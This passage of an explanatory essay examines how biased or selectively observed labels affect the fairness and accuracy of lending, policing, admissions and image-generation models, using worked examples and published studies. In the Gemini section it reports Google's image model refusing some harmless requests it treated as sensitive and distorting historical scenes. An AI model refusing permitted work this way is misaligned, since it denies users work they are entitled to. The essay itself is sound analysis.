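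They first trained models on text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. These lists identified an applicant's gender almost perfectly. To measure the effect, the researchers changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and recorded how much the predicted score moved. They derived a formula for the average advantage of appearing male, and with their estimates it is

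advantage = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

The first number is the model's slight preference for women when nobody had skewed the scores. The 0.91 measures how strongly the changes affect the model's ability to tell men from women. If b is 1, appearing male adds about 1.2 points. When b reached 2.5, the top fifth of applicants included hardly any women. Removing names and pronouns was not enough to hide gender, since the remaining text still revealed it fairly well.

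Isley and colleagues then worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 items that matter for the decision, such as past courses and the content of recommendation letters, and had a language model grade each application on every item. Models that used these grades as input fitted the biased scores less well than the others did, so a developer comparing models on those scores would have rejected them. Yet they predicted the original scores best, and they selected the class with the highest original scores and the most even balance of men and women.

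The rubric works because it contains little information about gender, and the added bias depended only on gender. When the researchers instead biased the scores towards applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the rubric models learned to favour them, because the rubric records what people studied. The quality of the admitted class then fell as the bias grew. A rubric therefore protects against only some biases, so the developer needs to know which kind the labels have. The results come from a single programme.

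### When fairness only seems to cost accuracy

Label bias can make fairness and accuracy look like a trade-off when there is none. Many researchers describe the two this way, saying that a model has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Consider two models in history (b), one that copies the lender's records and one that is right about every borrower.

| | Accuracy by the records | Accuracy by real payments | Approved in A | Approved in B |
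|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 100% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Right about every borrower | 90% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The second model disagrees with 200 of the 2,000 labels, and all 200 of those labels are wrong. Accuracy is ten points lower with equal approval rates when measured against the records, but ten points higher when measured against what people actually paid.

Researchers often justify a fairness method by pointing out that the training labels are biased, and then use labels with the same bias to measure how much accuracy the method loses. *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), by Michael Wick, Swetasudha Panda and Jean-Baptiste Tristan, criticises this inconsistency. Wick and colleagues ran experiments in which they controlled the type and amount of bias, so they could score models against the unbiased labels. The conflict between fairness and accuracy then disappeared, and in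 some cases making a model fairer also made it more accurate. They chose the biases themselves, so the experiments show that this can happen but not how often it does in real data.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that researchers who plot fairness against accuracy on a trade-off curve have already assumed that the two compete, like cars and planes built from a fixed supply of steel. They point out that "accuracy" usually means agreement with the labels, and that equal opportunity depends on the same labels. They add that researchers write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about the cost of accuracy, so only fairness has to be justified.

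Their example is a lender whose data mark qualified black applicants as likely defaulters. Those labels are wrong, as in history (b), and the criticism is convincing in that case. They also question whether collecting more data about disadvantaged people is a reasonable solution. That doubt applies to the bank statements suggested above, because the lender would be asking people in group B to prove something it takes on trust from group A.

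### When the cost is real

The same point holds for imperfect models. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy that any model could achieve on a given dataset. They start from each person's probability c of having the positive label. The most accurate decision is to approve people whose c is at least 0.5, and each person's expected error is then c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. For the lender, the expected error is 0.1 for each of the 1,200 people with high savings and 0.4 for each of the 800 with low savings. The average is 0.22, so no model that uses only savings can be more than 78 percent accurate.

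This model approves 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. A developer can equalise the rates with the least loss of accuracy by lowering the threshold for B and raising it for A. With groups of equal size, the thresholds become 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A. Nobody in A loses a loan, and the lender approves 400 of the 600 people in B with low savings. According to the records, 160 of those 400 repay and 240 default, so the model makes 80 more errors than before.

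If the lender lost 200 payment records, all from people with low savings, then 440 of those 600 people actually repaid. The table shows how the additional loans affect accuracy in each case.

| | Accuracy if the records are right | Accuracy if 200 payments are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only people with high savings | 78% | 68% |
| Also approve 400 people in group B with low savings | 74% | 77% |

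The same change in lending lowers accuracy by four points if the records are right and raises it by nine if they are wrong. Sharma and colleagues call their estimate a fundamental limit, and it does limit how closely a model can agree with the labels. Whether it also limits how well a model can predict repayment depends on the quality of the records, which their method takes as given.

In history (c) the records are right, so the first column applies and the trade-off returns. Redlining explains why so many people in group B have low savings, but 240 of the 400 new borrowers still default. No correction method can remove this trade-off, because the labels contain no errors.

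Cooper and Abrams are right that treating accuracy and fairness as competitors is a choice. A lender might reasonably decide to give up four points of accuracy to make 400 more loans to a group that earlier lenders shut out. The lower accuracy would still hurt both the lender and the borrowers who default.

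## What happens when decisions produce the labels they are judged by

The lender has 2,000 labels because it made 2,000 loans. Applicants it refused have no label, and the terms it set may have affected who repaid. Accuracy, calibration and error rates all compare a model's predictions with these labels, so the lender's past decisions partly determine which model looks best.

### Applicants without a repayment record

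Suppose 1,500 people in group B applied for loans and the lender refused 500 of them. Of the 1,000 who got loans, 600 repaid, so the recorded repayment rate is 60 percent, but it covers only the people the lender approved. The rate for all 1,500 applicants could have been anywhere from 40 percent, if all 500 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 73 percent, if all of them would have repaid.

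Researchers call these selective labels because they exist only for people who received a particular decision. Courts have the same problem. *Ground(less) Truth* notes that researchers can observe rearrest only among defendants whom a judge released.

The missing labels matter more for some models than for others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. A model stricter than the company's loan officers was easy to check, because the people it would have refused had already borrowed and the company knew whether they had repaid. When the model would have approved someone an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

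If a new model would approve 200 of the 500 refused applicants, anywhere from 0 to 200 of those approvals might correct the lender's mistakes, and the rest would be new mistakes. More files from the same officers would not narrow that range.

Developers often fill in the missing outcomes by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by assuming that refused and approved applicants with the same recorded features would have repaid at the same rate, and that everyone had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails if loan officers learn something in interviews that they don't write down, such as that an applicant is about to lose a job. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another method, which counts a case as a bad outcome if several decision-makers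 consistently reject such cases. If all the officers share a prejudice, this method labels the applicants they reject because of it as bad outcomes.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose two loan officers each see 100 randomly assigned applicants. The lenient officer approves 90 and the strict one 70. To test a model, the developer starts with the lenient officer's 90 borrowers, whose outcomes are all on file, and removes the 20 whom the model scores as riskiest. That leaves 70 loans to compare with the strict officer's 70.

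| | Lenient officer | Strict officer | Lenient officer's loans, minus the model's 20 riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Defaulted | 27 | 18 | 13 |

At the same approval rate, the model's choices lead to five fewer defaults than the strict officer's, and this comparison doesn't require guessing how refused applicants would have behaved.

The comparison assumes that the two officers see similar applicants, and it can only test models at least as strict as the most lenient officer. Some of the model's apparent success may also be due to that officer, who had already turned away ten people, perhaps because of something they said in an interview. A model working alone would have to judge those ten as well. Contraction can't support the earlier estimate that New York judges could jail 42 percent fewer people without increasing crime, because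 that estimate relies on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Strict and lenient decision-makers may also use different criteria. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted models to individual judges' decisions. Models of one judge had error rates of about 6 percent on that judge's cases but much higher error rates on two other judges' cases, though models of another judge predicted a colleague's decisions about as well as that judge's own. When a model beats a strict judge, it may do so because that judge uses worse criteria.

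Random assignment also lets researchers compare how many people each officer refused who would have repaid. The strict officer made 20 fewer loans than the lenient one and had 9 fewer defaults. Since their applicants were alike, the strict officer must have refused about 11 more people who would have repaid, although nobody can say which 11. D'Amour explains that Ben-Michael and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2025 and applied it to a criminal justice case. If a trial randomly gives some decision-makers advice from an algorithm, researchers can calculate exactly how the advice changed the quality of decisions. They can only calculate a range for an algorithm that decides alone. D'Amour adds that defaults harm the lender, while mistaken refusals harm applicants.

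Evidence from real cases suggests that correcting for selection is worthwhile. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to estimate the misconduct rate under a judge who released everyone. If misconduct among released defendants were 18, 20 and 22 percent for judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants, a straight line through those points would reach 24 percent at full release. In their study, algorithms built with such corrections removed the measured discrimination and also predicted misconduct more accurately. These results come from past cases and do not show how judges would respond to the new scores.

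### When prejudice raises a group's scores

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, show that a model trained on a prejudiced officer's loans can reverse the prejudice instead of copying it. Their main example is police searches, but they extend the analysis to loans and hiring.

1. Each applicant has recorded features X, such as savings, and unrecorded features U, such as how they answer questions in an interview.
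2. A loan officer sees both and correctly estimates the applicant's chance of repaying.
3. The officer approves people in group A if that chance is at least c, and people in group B only if it is at least c + τ. The number τ measures the prejudice.
4. A developer receives the files of the approved applicants, without U, and trains a model to predict repayment from X and group.

Suppose 300 applicants from each group have identical files. Through interviews, the officer finds that in each group 100 people have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 100 have a 70 percent chance and 100 have a 50 percent chance. The officer requires at least a 60 percent chance from group A and 80 percent from group B. In A, 200 people get loans and 160 repay. In B, only the 100 people with a 90 percent chance get loans, and 90 repay. The model therefore gives group B the higher score. Rambachan and Roth call this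 bias reversal, and they prove that under their assumptions a higher threshold for B can never lower B's score.

The result depends on which label the developer chooses.

| The model predicts | Training data | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Approved applicants | 80% | 90% |
| The officer's approval | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Approval followed by repayment | All applicants | 53% | 30% |
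| *Actual chance of repaying* | | *70%* | *70%* |

A model copies the officer's prejudice if it predicts approval or counts every refused applicant as a failure. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software commonly use past decisions as labels, and that some medical models count missing outcomes as negative.

Even with bias reversal, both groups' scores in the top row are too high, B's by more. A lender that approved everyone scoring at least 0.75 would lend to all 600 people and, using the earlier figures, lose an average of $40 per loan.

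The result also requires the prejudice to take the form of a higher bar for group B, though the officer's estimates can contain random errors. An officer who relies on stereotypes, or whose estimates are less precise for one group, might produce a different pattern. If the developer leaves group membership out of the model, the effect can be in either direction. Above all, the outcomes must be measured without bias. If the lender's system lost a quarter of group B's payments, as in history (b), group B's 90 percent would fall to 67.5 percent and B would again score below A.

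Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which let police stop, question and search people on the street. They kept only stops that led to a search, treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as unrecorded, and then deleted some searches to simulate different levels of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice against African Americans increased, a model that predicted contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model that predicted searches put more in that half.

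### Patrols that go where police recorded crime

Selective labels can compound when each round of decisions creates the data for the next. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which police plan patrols using software that forecasts where crime will occur. PredPol, a widely used program, treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted crime rate for the same area.

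In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated running PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). Estimates based on a public health survey suggested that drug use was much more widespread than the arrests. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, says the algorithm would have sent police back to neighbourhoods they already over-policed. A column from the American Mathematical Society explains that when Lum and Isaac assumed extra patrols led to extra arrests, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the same places.

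The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends this assumption by saying that about 65 percent of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing. It adds that the feedback would occur even if the estimates were wrong, because patrols would skew data that started out representative. The Markup (2021) reports that the study did not use forecasts PredPol had made for an actual police force, and that independent studies of such software were rare because the companies had not published their data.

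*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day an officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Suppose patrols find a crime 20 percent of the time on the north side of a city and 30 percent of the time on the south side. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should match each area's share of crime, which here means sending 60 percent of them south. The records start at that ratio, with 40 incidents in the north and 60 in the south, and the police send 100 patrols a round. The table shows the expected results.

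| Round | Patrols (north, south) | Crimes found (north, south) | Total records (north, south) | South's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 40, 60 | 60% |
| 1 | 40, 60 | 8, 18 | 48, 78 | 61.9% |
| 2 | 38.1, 61.9 | 7.6, 18.6 | 55.6, 96.6 | 63.5% |
| 3 | 36.5, 63.5 | 7.3, 19.0 | 62.9, 115.6 | 64.8% |

The south side's higher crime rate counts twice, since it attracts more patrols and each patrol finds more crime. If n is an area's number of records and λ is its crime rate, the south's expected share of new records is

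(n_south × λ_south) / (n_north × λ_north + n_south × λ_south)

when it should be λ_south / (λ_north + λ_south). Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are 11 and 10 percent. If the rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

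Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback, because they enter the records regardless of where the police are. If reported crimes and crimes the police discover get equal weight, and the reporting is accurate, the south's share in this example settles at about 65 percent, which is much closer to the correct 60 percent but still too high.

The proposed correction is to discard some of the records of crimes that patrols discover. If police go to an area 60 percent of the time, they drop 60 percent of the records of crimes they find there. In round 1, they would drop 40 percent of the 8 crimes found in the north, leaving 4.8, and 60 percent of the 18 found in the south, leaving 7.2. The new records then have the correct north-to-south ratio of 40 to 60. Survey researchers use the same principle when they give less weight to people whom they were more likely to sample.

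Ensign and colleagues tried the correction on Lum and Isaac's data. One Oakland area began with 609 recorded incidents and another with 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, although estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. The uncorrected urn model eventually sent every patrol to the first area, while the corrected model sent about 61 percent there, which matches the estimated difference in drug use. PredPol's algorithm also moved to about that split once the researchers filtered its input, though its forecasts remained erratic.

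These results come from theory and simulation. The correction assumes that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate in both areas. If officers stop more people on the south side and so find a larger share of the crime there, discarding records in proportion to patrols does not correct for that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail in that case.

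### Collecting more data with biased labels

When a model performs poorly for one group, developers often collect more data about that group. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) studies methods that use the current model to choose which cases to label next. Some of these methods collect more labels from the group on which the model is less accurate. As with patrols, the model's past results determine where people look.

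One experiment used American census data from 1994, labeled by whether each person earned more than $50,000. About a third of men and a tenth of women did. Li and colleagues imagined a developer who uses income as a stand-in for what people deserve to earn given their skills. To create the "true" labels, they changed randomly chosen women's labels from low to high until the women's rate matched the men's. They trained models on the original labels, starting with 10 people and adding up to 200.

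The models were more accurate for women than for men when measured against the original labels, but less accurate for women when measured against the "true" labels. As the data grew, the first gap narrowed and the second widened. A developer with only the original labels would conclude that the models needed to improve for men and that collecting more data was narrowing the gap.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,471 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensive language. As a deliberate worst case, they trained on each tweet's label from whichever available worker was most biased against African American English. Their "gold standard" also came from the collection of 25,000 tweets in which Sap and colleagues had found that workers more often labelled the dialect offensive. The experiments show that extra data can make a hidden gap worse, but not how often this happens.

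### When a forecast changes the outcome

Decisions can affect the outcomes themselves, as well as which outcomes people observe. Suppose the lender stops refusing people who score below 0.75 and charges them more interest instead. Suppose also that everyone in both groups has an 80 percent chance of repaying a low-interest loan and a 60 percent chance of repaying a high-interest one. If an old model gives members of group A a score of 0.8 and members of group B a score of 0.6, the new records will show that 80 percent of A and 60 percent of B repaid.

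The file would look the same as in histories (a), (b) and (c). Both scores are perfectly calibrated, and retraining on the new records would reproduce them. Yet the groups differ only in what the lender charged them. A score of 0.8 for group B would have been equally correct, because it would have led to cheaper loans.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized this effect and called it performative prediction. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes a model as performatively stable if its predictions are calibrated to the outcomes that follow from acting on them. In the example, 0.6 and 0.8 are both stable scores for group B.

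A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss once its effect on outcomes is included. For group B, the average squared loss is 0.24 with the score of 0.6 and 0.16 with the score of 0.8, because repayment is easier to predict when more people repay. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be calibrated to the outcomes it produces and still have the highest possible loss. An accuracy test on past records would not reveal this, because those records contain only the outcomes that followed the old scores.

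*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) therefore treats the prediction as one of the causes of the outcome. To measure the prediction's effect, the lender needs to compare similar people who received different scores or terms. Its existing records don't allow this comparison, because everyone in group B paid the higher rate. The lender could make the comparison possible by offering the lower rate to a random sample of group B.

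There is historical evidence that predictions can do this. Sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in 2003 that a formula for pricing stock options "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* goes further and claims that all applied machine learning is performative, so institutions should keep revising their systems instead of looking for a stable point. The lending example supports part of this advice, because a stable point may be a bad one. But the size of the effect has to be measured. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, and a credit score that leaves the terms of a loan unchanged may have little effect on repayment.

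### What feedback means for the four views

People who defend recorded outcomes as the standard want to predict what will happen if the lender approves a loan on particular terms. Where past decisions selected the borrowers or affected their behaviour, the lender's records may not contain that information, and checking calibration cannot reveal the problem. To be consistent, people who hold this view should be willing to pay for experiments. If the lender approved a random 50 of the 500 applicants it had refused, and they repaid as often as group B's other borrowers, the test would cost about $6,000. Judges face a harder choice, because releasing defendants at random could put other people at risk.

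Feedback fits easily into the view that labels are measurements, because the chance of observing a case can also be recorded and corrected for, as in Ensign and colleagues' remedy. The lender would need to keep the files of refused applicants and note how likely each was to get a loan. Weighting cannot help with people who had no chance of approval, since there are no similar borrowers to count more heavily.

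For critics of unjust but accurate labels, feedback changes who is responsible. The lender could blame other banks for group B's defaults in history (c), but it cannot do so when its own interest rates caused them, which makes Hellman's argument about compounding injustice stronger. Lending more freely also affects later labels, because borrowers who default may find the next loan harder to get, as Liu and colleagues' work on delayed impact suggests. Rambachan and Roth's result matters for these critics too, because a higher score for group B could be a product of prejudice, so changes that simply raise the group's scores may not correct the injustice.

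The criticism of runaway feedback in predictive policing relies on facts that patrols did not create, even though predictive policing is perhaps the best example for those who hold that people construct every ground truth. Patrols do help create the records that later count as correct, but Ensign and colleagues can call 65 percent the wrong share of patrols only because they assume a crime rate that makes 60 percent right. Without some such fact, however hard it is to observe, a department that sent every patrol to one neighbourhood would have made no error about where crime occurs.

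## Which reference a language or image model should match

The lender can compare each prediction with a label, even if the label is wrong. A request for a picture of a chief executive has no such label, because a woman of 40 and a man of 60 are both correct answers. The same is true of a story about a nurse. Researchers who study generative models, which produce text and images, therefore compare the mix of people across many outputs with a reference, such as the mix in the workforce. Whether they find bias can depend on which reference they choose.

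### One occupation and two references

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that 33.0 percent of the country's 1.8 million chief executives in 2025 were women. Suppose an auditor asks each of three image models for 50 pictures of "a chief executive" and tests whether the share of women differs from a reference by more than chance would explain. The reference could be the official share or an equal split. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) treats any significant departure from a 1:1 ratio as bias.

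| Women in 50 pictures | Compared with 33% | Compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Too few women | Too few women |
| 17 | No significant difference | Too few women |
| 25 | Too many women | No significant difference |

The model that shows 17 women matches the official figure almost exactly but fails the test for equal shares (p = 0.03). The model that shows 25 women passes that test but fails the test against the official figure.

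Race makes the choice harder. In the United States, Black people are 5.6 percent of chief executives and 12.7 percent of all employed people. In 100 pictures of chief executives, an auditor might expect about 6 Black people if the reference is the occupation, or 13 if it is the workforce. Equal shares for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people would mean 25 Black people, although these groups overlap because Hispanic people can be of any race.

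Official figures also depend on how statisticians define an occupation. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) needed a single figure for "cleaner", but women are about 29 percent of janitors and building cleaners and about 89 percent of maids and housekeeping cleaners. They used a weighted average of 46 percent and warned that the right figure depends on which kind of cleaner someone means.

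Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) try to measure bias without an outside reference in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*. They look at which labels an image classifier tends to predict together, such as "female" and the name of an object. But different measures of association flagged different labels as biased, so the researcher still has to choose a standard.

### Image search in 2013

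The question predates generative models. In July 2013, Kay, Matuszek and Munson collected the top 100 Google image results for a range of occupations for *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They paid workers to label the gender of the people shown, and compared the results for 45 occupations with official employment figures. For an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, about 45 percent of the people in the results would have been women. The results also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes, though the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.06).

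Counting women misses some kinds of bias. Many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures, so a search could return the right number of women and still misrepresent them.

Kay and colleagues then tested whether search results affect what people believe. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation. Two weeks later, they saw search results with an altered share of women and estimated again. The results accounted for about 7 percent of the second estimate, so raising the share of women in the pictures from 33 to 50 percent would raise a viewer's estimate by about 1.2 percentage points. The experiment measured only the immediate effect of one set of results, so years of exposure might matter more.

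Participants also rated results higher when they matched an occupation's stereotype, so a search engine designed only to please its users could reinforce stereotypes. Kay and colleagues described three policies, accepting exaggerated stereotypes, matching the workforce, or balancing the genders, but endorsed none. Munson told the University of Washington (2015) that designers might reach different conclusions but should make "conscious choices".

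### Exaggerating a difference and reproducing it

Recent image models depart much further from the makeup of the workforce. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial models in July and August 2025, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4. Gupta and Brown made 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open models.

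| Jobs and models | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male jobs, 13 commercial models | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Jobs with no strong stereotype, same models | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female jobs, same models | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| Scientists, four Stable Diffusion models | 52% | 82–99% |
| Hair stylists, Stable Diffusion XL | 8% | 69% |

The commercial models exaggerated the real gender gap in stereotypically male jobs and created a gap in jobs that men and women hold about equally. In stereotypically female jobs, they nearly matched the real gap. Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes, but the figures support this only for the stereotypically male jobs. In all three groups, the models showed a larger share of men than the actual workforce has. Stable Diffusion XL reversed the real gap among hair stylists.

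People who prefer different references can agree that exaggeration is a fault. A model that shows 93 percent men is wrong by the employment figures and even further from equal shares. If it showed 81 percent, it would match the workforce, and people would again disagree about whether it should. Similarly, in the lender's case, everyone has reason to correct the lost payment records in history (b), but people still disagree about how to treat the accurate records in history (c).

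A model can exaggerate a disparity even if it has learned the correct proportions. If two-thirds of chief executives are men and a model always draws a chief executive of the most likely gender, every picture will show a man.

Averages across many jobs can obscure the difference between the two references. Contreras reports that the overall share of men ranged from 46.7 percent for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3 percent for Recraft V3. The list of jobs was balanced, so the average share of men in the real jobs was about 49 percent. A model that copied each job's actual share would therefore show almost the same overall share of men as one that showed equal numbers of men and women in every job.

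Both studies have weaknesses. Contreras works for the company whose software wrote the requests and judged the pictures, and used language models to look up the employment figures. Gupta and Brown used software to classify gender, checked only 50 of its classifications by eye, and found 48 correct. These errors are too small to explain the largest gaps. Gupta and Brown also found no steady improvement from one generation of models to the next. The share of men was about 77 percent in the two oldest models, rose to 81 percent in the next and fell to 70 percent in the newest.

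Age is a cleaner test because men and women in the American workforce do not differ systematically in age, so a model that matched the workforce would also treat them equally. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women consistently appeared younger than men. In service and production industries, women were older than men in census data but younger in Google's images.

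They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. When the model scored the résumés, it gave higher scores to older applicants, especially older men.

The comparison with the census is rough because it had to use whole industries rather than single occupations. Some of the images also reflected a real age gap. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger than male ones by their actual birth dates, probably because of who gets famous in entertainment. A model trained on such pictures can accurately reproduce the ages of men and women in film but misrepresent them in other occupations, such as accounting.

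### Difference awareness

Developers who try to remove stereotypes can also make a model deny real differences. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that most fairness tests for language models encourage this. Of 37 earlier tests they reviewed, 32 could give a perfect score to a model that ignored all group differences.

One classification divides tests of models into descriptive, normative and correlation tests. Descriptive tests cover facts, such as what share of chief executives are women. Normative tests cover values, such as whether companies should appoint more women. Correlation tests do not specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The prompt "Draw a chief executive" does not specify this either, so counting the women in the pictures cannot show bias until someone chooses a reference.

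Wang and colleagues built four descriptive and four normative tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half the questions the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They score a model on two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

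Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly distinguishes them in 400 that don't. It scores 0.6 on both measures. If its developer makes it less likely to distinguish groups, the counts might fall to 300 and 100. Contextual awareness would rise to 0.75, but difference awareness would drop to 0.3, slightly worse than guessing among the three possible answers.

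Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. When the researchers instructed three of the larger models to, for example, avoid bias and stereotypes, difference awareness fell in nearly every test. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither men nor women were. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences also led models to make more distinctions where none were justified.

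The results on factual questions are the most convincing, because an answer that misstates employment figures is wrong whatever someone thinks of those figures. The normative tests depend on disputed values. One is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit members of a particular group into an occupation, and an opponent of affirmative action would reject some of the answers scored as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers choose the tests that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

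### Gemini's pictures of people

A prominent example of the same problem in images came from Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. About three weeks after it became able to draw people, users began sharing historically false pictures it had made. Gizmodo (2024) described images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

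The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably do not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

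Raghavan does not explain in his account how the tuning worked or how often it failed, and users had picked out the pictures that spread online. Those pictures still show that adding diversity can make a picture false. Equal shares are the wrong reference for German soldiers in 1943, and so are the shares in today's German army.

Historical facts do not always determine what a single picture should show. Some women worked as doctors in 1950, so a picture of a woman doctor from that year is not an error. If 50 of 100 such pictures of doctors showed women, though, the set would give a false impression of how common women were among doctors.

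### Matching the reference to the request

No single reference suits every request, even for the same occupation.

| Request | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| A realistic scene of 100 American chief executives | Present employment, or about 33 women |
| Chief executives for a school careers booklet | Equal shares |
| A chief executive who is a Black woman | The user's words |
| The directors of an American railway in 1890 | The historical record |
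| "A chief executive", with no other detail | Not settled by the request |

Employment figures are a suitable reference when a user asks a model to show the world as it is. A newspaper that illustrated an article about executive pay with equal numbers of male and female executives would hide the inequality it was reporting. But the figures differ between countries and change over time, and a model that copies them may help preserve the inequality if pictures influence which careers people consider.

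The best argument for equal shares is that some pictures are meant to show who could do a job. A careers booklet in which two-thirds of the executives are men may discourage girls without telling them anything they need to know about the work. Like statistical parity in lending, equal shares ignore the existing difference between groups. If a model applied them everywhere, users might conclude that the difference had disappeared.

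The user's context should take priority when it settles the matter, such as when the user specifies a person's race or a historical setting. Trying to infer what the user left out causes problems. For example, a model that guessed the user's gender and showed female executives to women and male executives to men would itself be stereotyping. Preference labels are also a poor substitute for missing context, because annotators may favour pictures that match stereotypes, as participants did in Kay and colleagues' experiment.

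For open requests, Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user choose. Google Translate does this with the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which does not specify gender, by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". An image tool asked for a chief executive could similarly show two women and two men in every set of four pictures. If it instead chose each person's gender at random, based on the official share of women among chief executives, about one user in five would see four men.

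A story about a nurse usually needs only one nurse, so a language model could ask the user about the character or leave the nurse's gender unstated. Asking is impractical when software produces thousands of stories or pictures with nobody reviewing them. The developer then has to choose the gender proportions, which a user cannot infer from a single result.

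## Which reference discrimination law accepts

Lenders and employers have less freedom to choose a reference than developers of image models often do, because discrimination law restricts which differences between groups they may act on. Statutes rarely mention ground truth, but courts sometimes have to decide whether an accurate record of past inequality justifies an unequal decision.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

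With narrow exceptions, EU law forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute such as ethnicity or sex. Accuracy is not a general defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. If A and B were ethnic groups, the lender would discriminate directly by using its simplest model, which scored people only by group, even though the scores match the repayment rates.

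Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, gives the example of a minimum height for a job, which excludes more women than men. Once a claimant shows the disadvantage, the burden of proof shifts to the employer or lender, who can dispute the disadvantage or show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. A fire service, for instance, can justify physical requirements on safety grounds.

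The lender's model that scores people by their savings approves 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, so the lender would probably have to justify using it. The obvious argument is that the lender has a legitimate interest in being repaid.

### Hacker on faulty data and real differences

Hacker (2018), in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, warned that the statistical basis of machine learning generally offers companies "a fast-track to justification". A company can point to its model's accuracy as evidence that the model serves a legitimate aim.

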